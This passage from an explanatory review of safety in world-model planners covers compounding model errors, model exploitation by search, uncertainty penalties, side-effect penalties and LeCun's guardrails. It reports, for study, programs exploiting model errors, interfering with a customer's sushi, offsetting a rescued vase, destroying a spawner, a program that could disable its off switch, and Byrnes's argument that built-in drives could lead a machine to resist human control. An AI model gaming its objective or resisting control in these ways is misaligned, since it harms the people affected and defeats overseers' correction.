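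*Unfamiliar scenes.* PLDM could handle new mazes because the walls and movements were the same as in training, only arranged differently. New objects are harder. Zhang and colleagues found that in unfamiliar surroundings, video generators may not follow commands and may instead produce what was common in their training data.

*Speed.* PLDM took 13.4 seconds to plan and run a 200-step episode, about 100 times as long as a policy. That is only 67 milliseconds per step, but its world was tiny. Making fewer predictions saves time but can reduce performance. In World-in-World, one model's recognition score was 53.4% with an average of three predictions per episode and 61.0% with eleven. The system in *Imagining Before Acting* runs a full search only when the policy's proposed step seems untrustworthy. It matched the success of constant planning with about half as many searches, and clearly beat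 imitation on four sets of simulated tasks and two real tasks. But a supervisor who relied on reviewing plans might have none to review for the steps where the system skipped the search.

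## What goes wrong when the planner trusts a faulty model?

Planning with a faulty model causes two main problems. Errors grow as a rollout gets longer, and a search tends to select plans whose costs the model underestimates. Both can happen even when the cost function is sound and the model is accurate on average. (A planner with an accurate model can also do harm if its cost leaves something out, but that is a separate problem.)

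### How errors grow over a rollout

After the first step of a rollout, the model predicts from a state that is already slightly wrong. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling small drones, points out that earlier errors shift the starting point of every later prediction.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the resulting error can become. Let $e$ be the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct state. Let $L$ be the growth factor, the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two states. If two boxes start 1 mm apart and the same push can leave them 1.2 mm apart, but never more, $L$ is 1.2. Each step multiplies the old error by at most $L$ and adds at most $e$, so the error $E_H$ after $H$ steps satisfies

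$$E_H \le L\,E_{H-1} + e \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_H \le e\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}\right) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is exactly 1, the bound is simply $eH$. The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 1 mm.

| Growth factor | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| 1.0 | 5 mm | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| 1.2 | 7 mm | 187 mm | 7.3 m |

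A box sliding along a guide rail might have a growth factor $L$ below 1, because the rail corrects small differences. A box that the arm pushes slightly off centre may turn a little more with each push, which gives a factor above 1. The straight path in the box example is forty steps long, and an error of 7.3 m is impossible on a table. The formula gives a worst case, which Asadi and colleagues show is exact for simple linear models. For a long rollout with $L$ above 1, an engineer mostly learns from it that the model comes with no useful guarantee.

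The bound also requires $e$ to hold for every state and action, but a test on recorded pushes usually measures the average error in familiar situations, which can be much smaller. Asadi and colleagues suggest limiting how sharply a network's predictions can change, which lowers the model's own growth factor. But real contact is abrupt. A box that passes 1 mm from a glass leaves it standing, while shifting the box's path 2 mm toward the glass knocks it over. A very smooth model may therefore have a larger one-step error near contact, where accuracy matters most.

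Part of the problem comes from training. According to *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), developers train video world models to continue real, clean footage, but during a rollout the models have to continue their own imperfect footage. The paper's remedy is to train the model further on its own rollouts. Rao and colleagues also train on whole rollouts, but in latent space, and their model predicted long flights more accurately than earlier methods. A drone flew outdoors using this model, which had learned only in simulation. The model still feeds its predicted latent states back in as input, so training on rollouts slows the growth of errors but doesn't remove the cause.

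Another approach is to take fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared short and long steps on recordings of real robot arms. A model that took up to 16 small steps to predict two seconds ahead was more accurate for the first second, but a model that made each prediction in a single step was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds onwards. *World Models* describes a system that predicts several future states at once and performed 44% better than one-step models on simulated walking and running tasks. Gains in long video prediction can be smaller. The method in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) reduced a standard measure of image error after 64 frames from 0.233 to 0.204 on one set of robot recordings.

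### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose every available plan has a true cost of 10. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

| Plans compared | Predicted cost of the chosen plan | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
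| 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 10 |

In this case, more search makes the forecast more misleading, because the planner finds only larger underestimates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It results from choosing the plan with the lowest forecast and requires no intent to exploit anything.

Model errors can also lead the planner to choose a worse plan. Suppose the planner compares 99 unfamiliar plans like those above with one familiar plan, whose true cost is 8 and whose cost the model predicts exactly. The familiar plan is the best, but the planner almost never picks it, because at least one of the others nearly always has a predicted cost below 8. The planner then picks a plan with a predicted cost of about 5 and a true cost of 10.

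In practice, similar plans tend to share the model's errors, so 1,000 similar plans offer fewer than 1,000 separate chances for an error to make a plan score better than it should. But the cross-entropy method concentrates its later samples around plans that scored well, which can lead it further into a region where the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* controller, which did well only in the imagined game, shows that a policy can also learn to exploit a model's errors.

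Wang and colleagues distinguish two cases that look alike from outside. In the first, the model's output doesn't indicate that its prediction is unreliable, and the remedy is a better model. In the second, the model outputs high uncertainty but the planner doesn't use it, so the way the planner scores plans needs to change. Attackers can also cause prediction errors, for example by tampering with training data or sensor input.

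### Faults in driving and robot models

In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) investigated which kinds of fault occur in practice. The researchers, from Huawei, the University of Pisa and four other universities, collected outputs from 12 models. Six generated video of driving or robot scenes, and six generated movements for vehicles or robots.

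They sorted the faults in the videos into five categories. Two AI systems then graded the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic.

| Category | Example of a fault | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | A truck has an odd shape | 2.2–2.6 |
| Consistency over time | A car suddenly appears from behind a truck | 1.8–2.2 |
| Following the instruction | A robot moves the lid but not the object it was told to move | 3.0–3.2 |
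| Physics | Traffic lights float in the air | 2.3–3.0 |
| Traffic rules | A truck crosses while the signals change inconsistently | 1.9–2.7 |

The models' overall averages ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. Consistency over time scored lowest, which is worrying because a planner needs objects to persist from one step to the next. But one AI system graded the first three categories and another graded the last two, so small differences between categories may reflect differences between the graders. Baraldi and colleagues consider human judgement the most reliable way to assess such faults.

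The failure categories for the six control models covered not following the instruction or reaching the goal, and physical faults such as collisions, bad grasps, and traffic violations. Octo moved the correct object in 47.9% of 288 simulated subtasks but put it in the right place in only 16%. On 75 new instructions, those figures fell to 16% and zero. RT-1-X did worse than Octo on the familiar instructions but better on the new ones, placing the object correctly in 4% of them. RoboGen violated physical constraints in 45.5% of 11 tasks, often several times per task, compared with about 5% for the other two. In one driving example, two cars controlled by separate copies of the same model collided.

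The review gives scores and failure rates but doesn't count each fault, so it can't show which fault is most common. It also defines world models broadly enough to include Octo and RT-1-X, which are policies that make no forecasts, so their failures are weak evidence about prediction. The video scores are more relevant, but a low score doesn't show whether a fault would have led a robot to do something dangerous. For example, a missing pedestrian may badly mislead a planner, while a truck with an odd shape may not affect it.

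### Errors that change the decision

Wang and colleagues call an error *decision-critical* if it changes something about the plans that matters for safety, such as which are feasible, how the safest ones rank, how much margin they leave, or which action the planner selects. Pixel errors in the background usually aren't decision-critical.

In the box example, the detour adds 2 seconds. If people would accept a 20-second delay to save the glass, the planner takes the detour when the predicted probability of the glass breaking on the straight path is above 0.1.

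| Real probability | Predicted probability | Error | Path chosen | Decision-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Detour | No |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Straight | Yes |

Only the smaller error changes the plan. If the glass mattered less, the threshold would move and the larger error would become critical.

Average accuracy can rank models in the wrong order. In a test of 100 pushes, two of which hit a glass, model A might be off by 5 mm on every push. Model B might predict the other 98 pushes perfectly but predict that the glass will stay still in those two, when it actually moves 10 cm. Model B ranks higher because its average error is 2 mm, but a planner using it is more likely to break the glass.

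Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a test that compares a model $M$ with a changed version $M'$:

$$\text{DCE}(M, M') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(M, z, \mathcal{A}) \neq G(M', z, \mathcal{A}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the current latent state, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate plans, and $G$ lists the safety-relevant facts about those plans according to a model. Developers could use the test to check whether a software update changes any important choice. But the result applies only to the plans and situations tested, and comparing two models can't show which one is right. To find errors, developers need a trustworthy reference, such as recorded outcomes or an accurate simulator. They also have to look at the consequences of each change in ranking, because a trivial change and a dangerous one both score 1.

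### Combining several models

Chua and colleagues used their *ensemble* of five networks in a planner named PETS. Each network predicts a range of possible next states instead of a single one. To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS runs 20 imagined rollouts with different networks and averages the rewards. It uses model-predictive control and retrains the networks after each trial on all the data it has recorded.

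PETS matched the performance of PPO, a widely used method without a world model, on a simulated running cheetah with 1/125 as much experience. Chua and colleagues also compared kinds of model and found that ensembles whose networks each predicted a range of outcomes did best on all but the simplest of four tasks, while a single network that predicted one definite outcome did worst. The choice of model mattered more than exactly how the program carried uncertainty through the rollout.

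The ensemble also made long horizons less harmful. As the imagined rollouts spread out, the average reward far in the future depends less on the candidate actions, so outcomes the model can't predict have little effect on which actions the planner chooses. A planner with a single definite forecast lacks this protection and performed worse when the horizon was too long.

PETS averages its networks' predictions but does not penalize plans on which they disagree. If one of five networks predicts that the glass will break, the planner treats the risk as roughly one in five. With the glass valued at 20 seconds, the straight path then counts as 8 seconds (4 plus a fifth of 20), and the planner takes the detour. If all five networks wrongly predict a clear path, the straight path counts as only 4 seconds and the arm goes straight.

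Chua and colleagues found a further weakness in each network's estimate of its uncertainty. Training does not control that estimate for situations outside the data, where it sometimes fell to zero or became enormous. They kept the estimate within the range found on the training data. This prevents absurd values, but an unfamiliar situation may still warrant more uncertainty than anything in that data.

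### Penalising uncertain predictions

A stronger approach makes uncertain plans look worse. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a method for learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the program can't correct its model by trying things out. It trains a policy in imagination using a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that if $u$ is always at least as large as the model's real error, and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised score can't exceed its real score.

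In practice they used the largest spread predicted by any network in an ensemble, which has no such guarantee, and chose $\lambda$ by hand. The table compares scores with and without the penalty, averaged over six training runs.

| Simulated task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running, as in the recordings | 6,406 | 6,409 |
| Two-legged walker, as in the recordings | 1,916 | 1,421 |
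| Cheetah jumping, after recordings of running | 4,017 | −981 |
| Four-legged "ant" running at an angle, after recordings of running straight | 2,531 | 19 |

The penalty made by far the most difference on the two new tasks, where the policy had to go beyond what was in its recordings. Both policies still scored higher than the best example in their recordings, so the penalty didn't stop them from doing something new. An ant trained to run at 45 degrees did almost as well as the best recording, but the method failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

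MOPO outperformed a similar method without the penalty for model uncertainty on 11 of 12 standard datasets. On the other, which contained many expert recordings of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 23.7 and the method without the penalty scored 56.0. Simply imitating the recordings worked better than either, scoring 111.9.

A penalty on unfamiliar plans that was tuned for a small search may be too weak once a faster computer lets the planner consider more plans. In the earlier example, if the planner adds a penalty of 4, twice the standard deviation, to the predicted cost of each unfamiliar plan, it chooses the familiar plan about 87% of the time when there are 99 unfamiliar ones, but only about 26% of the time when there are 999.

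A related method, MOReL, ends an imagined rollout when uncertainty exceeds a hard limit. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That is reasonable for a simulated cheetah, but a single risky step near a glass or a person may cause harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied MOPO's penalty to policies for real robots, so the choice between a hard limit and a softer penalty now also matters outside simulation.

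All these methods depend on the uncertainty estimate. Wang and colleagues cite work on COMBO, another method for learning from fixed recordings, which found cases where unreliable estimates reduced performance.

### Shorter horizons and frequent replanning

Shortening the rollout limits how far errors can grow. With a growth factor of 1.2, stopping after 5 steps instead of 20 reduces the error bound from 187 mm to 7 mm. When training a policy, developers can still cover a long task by starting many short rollouts from different recorded states.

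A planner with a short horizon can also miss a useful detour or a later collision, so shorter isn't always better. The best length depends on the model. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts produced better policies throughout the range tested. This is probably partly because the policy received a reward only for success, and longer rollouts succeeded more often, so cutting them short would have removed most of what it could learn from.

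Replanning after each observation removes accumulated error, but it can't undo damage or correct a model that makes the same mistake each time. *CriticJEPA* describes a maze planner that kept forecasting progress while its real error stayed almost unchanged. Supervisors can therefore treat it as a warning sign when forecasts keep improving but the machine gets no closer to its goal.

### Calibration and confident mistakes

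A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. Among paths that it gives a 1% chance of breaking the glass, about 1% should break it. Developers can check this on recordings that the model didn't train on and adjust its probabilities.

Wang and colleagues warn that a model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on the plans that a planner selects. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 paths a 1% risk of breaking the glass, and 10 of them would break it. The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But if those 10 are the shortest because they cut close to the glass, a planner that prefers short paths will choose one of them and break the glass every time. Developers therefore need to test calibration on the plans the planner picks, and again whenever they change the search or the objective.

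The hardest case is a model that is wrong and gives no sign of uncertainty. IROM Lab, a robotics group at Princeton, writes that "a model that's confidently wrong is dangerous" and lists how to rigorously measure a world model's uncertainty as an open research question.

The glass might be so transparent that the robot's camera can't distinguish it from the table. All five networks in an ensemble would then predict a clear path, so the penalty for disagreement would be small. The model may still be well calibrated on recordings without a glass. A short horizon wouldn't make the glass visible, and neither would replanning, which uses the same camera. The arm would hit the glass even if every remedy worked as designed.

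Scoring the chosen plan again with a second model can reveal errors that the two models don't share. In the example where every plan costs 10, a second model with independent errors would predict a cost of 10 on average for the winning plan, however many plans the planner had searched. That prediction would be more useful to an operator than the planner's 3.5. But a second model trained on the same camera images would probably miss the transparent glass too, as would a safety filter that relied on those images. Detecting the glass requires information from another source, such as a touch sensor, a depth sensor that can detect glass, or a person who knows it is there.

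## Why does a planner with an accurate model still cause side effects?

Suppose the model in the box example correctly predicts that the 4-second straight path breaks the glass and the 6-second detour doesn't. If the cost function counts only time, the planner still chooses the straight path, and the glass breaks as predicted. A more accurate model wouldn't change this choice, because the cost function doesn't depend on whether the glass breaks.

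Designers could add the glass to the cost function, but the next table might have a phone or a half-finished jigsaw on it, and they would have to think of everything in advance. Such surprises are common in ordinary jobs. In one task from *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (2025), opening a microwave door would knock a tennis ball off the desk, so the robot has to move the ball first. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues relate this difficulty to the *frame problem* in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). The frame problem is an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything an action does not change. They and others have looked for a penalty that covers unwanted changes in general, including ones the designers didn't foresee.

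### Penalising lost options

A rule against irreversible actions would protect the glass, but it would forbid too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that breaks a vase by taking a short cut with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. They want to stop the first without stopping the second, so they use a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Simplified to one comparison at the end of a plan, and written as a cost, the plan's score becomes

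$$J = c + \beta\, d(s; s')$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the task, $s$ is the state the plan leads to, and $s'$ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The deviation $d$ measures how far $s$ falls short of $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

One candidate for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible step, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how much the robot has reduced its access to all possible states:

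$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

$R(s; x)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $s$ to $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't, so $d_{RR}$ is the fraction of states that the robot has put out of reach.

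Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a small grid world where a program has to push a box out of its way. On the shortest path, the program pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the side, where it can still be moved. The program can't return exactly to the starting state after either path, so the simpler measure penalised both equally, and the program took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

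In the glass example, every arrangement of the table comes in two versions, one with the glass intact and one with it broken. Both are reachable while the glass is intact. Once it breaks, half of the states are gone for good, so $d_{RR} = 0.5$. The detour loses nothing, because the arm can push the box back. The planner therefore takes the detour when

$$4 + 0.5\beta > 6, \quad \text{or} \quad \beta > 4$$

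At a weight of 2, the arm still goes straight, because the straight path has a total of 5 and the detour has a total of 6. At a weight of 6, the straight path's total rises to 7, so the arm takes the detour. If the straight path broke the glass only a quarter of the time, the average loss would be 0.125, and the weight would have to exceed 16 before the arm took the detour.

The right weight also depends on what else the robot has to break. Suppose the task includes cracking three eggs, and each egg, like the glass, is either intact or broken. Cracking the eggs makes seven eighths of the states unreachable. Breaking the glass as well removes only another sixteenth, so the robot now takes the detour only if $\beta$ exceeds 32. The measure also gives a paper cup and an heirloom the same importance. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learned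 from human feedback, but this requires someone to provide information about those values, which the general penalty was meant to avoid.

### Choosing a baseline

The penalty also depends on the baseline, and a poor choice can create new bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in 2018.

| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Bad behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
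| Starting state | The world as it was when the robot began | Preventing changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had done nothing since the start | Undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | Ignoring damage it has already set in motion |

The first problem, *interference*, was tested in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so under the starting-state baseline, relative reachability penalises the program when the customer eats, even though the program didn't cause it. The program learned to take the dish off the belt, although it could reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish.

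The inaction baseline solves this, because the customer also eats the sushi in the world where the program does nothing. But in another test, the belt carried a vase that would fall off the end and break, and the program earned a reward for rescuing it. Under the inaction baseline, the program took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt. It did this because the baseline was a world where the vase was already broken, and the rescue had made the broken-vase states take longer to reach. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

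Stepwise inaction counts each change once, when it happens, so undoing it later gains nothing. But it misses delayed damage. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The remedy is to predict what would happen if the robot took the action and then did nothing, predict what would happen if it did nothing from the start, and compare the two forecasts. With this addition, relative reachability passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

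Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues described a case it still does not handle. A robot has to open a door to go to the shops, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to spend time closing it. Krakovna and colleagues now recommend inaction from the start as the baseline because of this case, but that brings back the risk of offsetting. With this baseline, relative reachability had avoided offsetting only when it counted losses alone and ignored how long a state takes to reach.

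Doing nothing isn't always neutral. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that a program driving a car might rate letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action. They call the choice of baseline for training "very much an unsolved problem".

Inaction baselines require a forecast of what happens if the robot does nothing, which a world model can supply. This forecast is compared with one in which the robot acts. But if a random gust of wind topples a glass in only one of them, the difference looks like an effect of the robot's action. *Look Back* (2026) describes models that could reduce this problem. They take what actually happened and predict how a different action would have changed it, so the same gust appears in both versions. The paper uses these models to train policies more efficiently and doesn't test them on side effects.

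### Attainable utility and SafeLife

Relative reachability is hard to compute because it covers every pair of states. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task, and penalises actions that change how well the program could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the reduced reward as

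$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, P(s,a), \qquad P(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|Q_j(s,a) - Q_j(s,\text{wait})\big|$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $P$ is the penalty, $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, and "wait" means doing nothing for one step. $Q_j(s,a)$ is the most reward the program could later collect for goal $j$ if it first took action $a$. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to fill the glass with water. If $Q_j$ is 0.9 after doing nothing and 0 after a push that breaks the glass, that goal contributes 0.9 to the sum. A goal of moving the gripper to the left contributes almost nothing. The formula counts gains in $Q_j$ as well as losses. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, counting gains kept a program from disabling its off switch.

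Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley built to measure side effects. It is played on a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The program earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns around and between its targets. Disturbing one cell can set off a long chain of changes.

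SafeLife scores side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a game with how they would have looked if the program had never acted. Some levels contain *spawners*, which create new cells at random, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare averages over 1,000 later moments instead of single snapshots. When they trained programs only for reward, the programs learned the tasks but did a lot of damage.

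In AUP's tests, a small network learned from random play to compress the program's view of the grid into one number, which was the only auxiliary goal. The table compares PPO training with and without the AUP penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% of PPO's |
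| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% of PPO's |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |

A single arbitrary goal worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can reveal the damage. They measured these results on the training levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO. When they raised the weight $\lambda$ far enough, the program stopped moving.

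A program given a cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without spawners but earned less reward. Near spawners, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Wainwright and Eckersley had found that the same kind of penalty led to interference, as their program would destroy a spawner to stop it from creating new cells.

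### Preserving future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the machine to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. They give the program an extra reward for the tasks it could still do. In simplified form, when the current task ends in state $s$, the extra reward is

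$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the task would take from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a task that needs the glass and takes ten steps contributes about 0.9 times its probability. If the glass is broken, the task contributes nothing. Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely to be the goal of the future task.

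By itself this reward causes interference, since a program that may later need the sushi has a reason to keep it from the customer. They therefore run a second, imaginary program from the state that inaction would have produced. A future task now counts only once both have finished it:

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}$$

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imaginary program can never finish a task that requires the sushi, so the real program gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when nothing happens by chance. In that case, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

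The table shows the average number of bad outcomes per episode in the grid worlds. In the last two worlds, the program collects coins, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
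| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method had a perfect record but needed too much memory to run on a grid with three boxes. The network could handle that grid but still left about one box stuck per episode. A physical robot would have to rely on estimates like the network's, because it has far too many possible states to list.

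### When the model leaves out the glass

All three penalties compare states, so they can protect only what the state contains. If the latent state omits the glass, the state after the straight path looks the same as it would with the glass intact. The estimated loss is zero, and the comparison becomes

$$4 + \beta \times 0 < 6$$

The planner takes the straight path for every penalty weight $\beta$, and its forecast includes no side effects. Raising the weight makes the robot more reluctant to cause any change its model does represent, but no more careful with the glass.

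Training can produce this omission in an otherwise accurate model. MuZero's training doesn't push the model to represent an object that doesn't affect the reward, and the higher levels of H-JEPA can lose anything that moves too unpredictably to forecast. Side effects often involve these things. Wainwright and Eckersley suggested that programs might estimate side effects with learned models, and cited MuZero as an example. But SafeLife's green patterns are worth no points by design, so training like MuZero's would push a model to represent them only where they affect cells that score. A model that is also trained to reconstruct images is a safer basis for a side-effect penalty.

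Computing the penalties also requires more from a model than the task does. The straight path takes 4 seconds, but checking whether the robot could restore the table afterwards may require predicting hundreds of steps of activity outside the task. The planner can also choose a plan because the model underestimates its damage, which is a form of model exploitation.

### Evidence from robots

Most of the evidence for these penalties still comes from small simulated worlds. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) noted that earlier work had mostly used simple grids, and it used SafeLife instead, which is also a grid. There seems to be no published test of relative reachability, AUP or the future-task reward on a physical robot, or with a large learned world model such as the JEPA family.

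Recent work borrows parts of these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) calculates a penalty from imagined outcomes and uses the stepwise inaction baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its weight automatically after each failure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested such agents for side effects instead of training them to avoid side effects.

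The closest robot experiment, in *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), uses the idea behind future tasks. Its robots receive one job after another in the same room. An ordinary planner loads mugs and bowls into a cabinet as fast as it can and may leave the mugs blocking the bowls. The anticipatory planner generates many plans for the current job and adds a network's estimate of the next job's expected cost to the cost of each plan. In simulation, this reduced the average cost per job by 32.7% when a robot had to reach objects among movable obstacles and by 16.7% when it loaded cabinets. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm.

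Dhakal and colleagues count something as a side effect only if it makes the robot's own later jobs harder. Their planner would protect the glass if a future job needed it, and otherwise ignore it. The planner also has no baseline. When they let the robot prepare the room before its first job, it moved the obstacles into a rough ring so that it could reach everything, which cut the average cost by 83.1%. That is a good result for a warehouse, but in someone's living room the same rearrangement would be a large change that nobody requested. An inaction baseline would remove the reward for it.

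### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's objection

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of the world-model company AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), argues that planners can be safe because their behaviour depends on an explicit objective. Slides by LeCun (2023) divide this objective into a task term and fixed *guardrail* terms that ensure safety. The planner looks for actions that keep the total low, so the guardrails apply to every action it chooses. LeCun (2024) describes the aim as systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". By contrast, he considers language models unsafe because they imitate text and have no objectives, according to a statement reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

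This helps with robots because an engineer can add a guardrail without retraining the world model, and can read one written by hand. But LeCun says the system must obey its guardrails, which makes them closer to rules than to penalties, so they have the omelette problem too. A guardrail against breaking anything would stop the cook from cracking eggs, and one that allows breaking eggs but not glasses requires the system to tell them apart. The planners described so far mostly lack guardrails. LeCun helped develop H-JEPA, but the costs that Zhang and colleagues give for it measure only the distance to a goal or subgoal.

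LeCun's proposal for autonomous machine intelligence places a machine's basic drives in an "intrinsic cost" that learning can't alter. It suggests terms for pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure at human joy, but doesn't explain how to write them. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that the first three could give a capable machine reasons to resist human control, and that nobody knows how to write the last.

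Byrnes imagines people rating video frames for whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings, then freeze it and install it as a guardrail. The network may be wrong about scenes unlike those people rated, and freezing it preserves its mistakes. A second network, which LeCun calls the critic, estimates how much intrinsic cost a plan will eventually lead to, and it may be wrong about plans unlike any the machine has tried. Planning makes both errors worse, because a search for low-cost plans favors plans whose cost these networks underestimate. This is model exploitation again, but the error is in the cost, so even a perfect world model would not prevent it.

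One commenter replied that LeCun's cost function would use the world model's latent state instead of raw video, which could make it more reliable. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the first problem but thought it would make rating harder, since people can't interpret latent states. A fixed cost function also conflicts with a model that keeps learning. If a guardrail uses one latent number to measure how close a person is, further training may change what that number represents, and the guardrail would then protect something else. Another commenter proposed training networks to translate latent states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people and safety checks to keep up. That might work, but slow updates give up much of the benefit of a model that learns.

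A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. It acknowledges that the result would not be provably safe but argues that other practical approaches aren't either. Byrnes also considers penalizing unfamiliar plans, much as MOPO penalizes uncertainty. He thinks the idea has some promise but expects the obvious versions to prevent a machine from learning or inventing anything new. That limitation matters less for a robot that moves boxes than for the scientific AI he has in mind.

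Engineers can also learn a guardrail from operators' interventions. The system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a world model for a robot hand to predict when a person will step in, and steers the policy away from those situations. Operators usually intervene before a failure, so the signal comes early enough to be useful. The system keeps this prediction out of the task reward because interventions reflect the operators' habits as well as real danger. The prediction would also help little with kinds of damage that no operator has yet had to prevent.

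Byrnes's objection is weakest where a sensor directly measures what people care about. LeCun's paper lists costs of this kind, such as excessive force on the robot's body or dangerous heat, and engineers can write them by hand without a latent state. These costs would not stop the robot from knocking over the glass, because that takes too little force to count as excessive. The robot would also need a cost for damage to things people value, and neither LeCun's paper nor the replies to Byrnes explain how to write one.

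## What changes when the model also predicts the supervisors?

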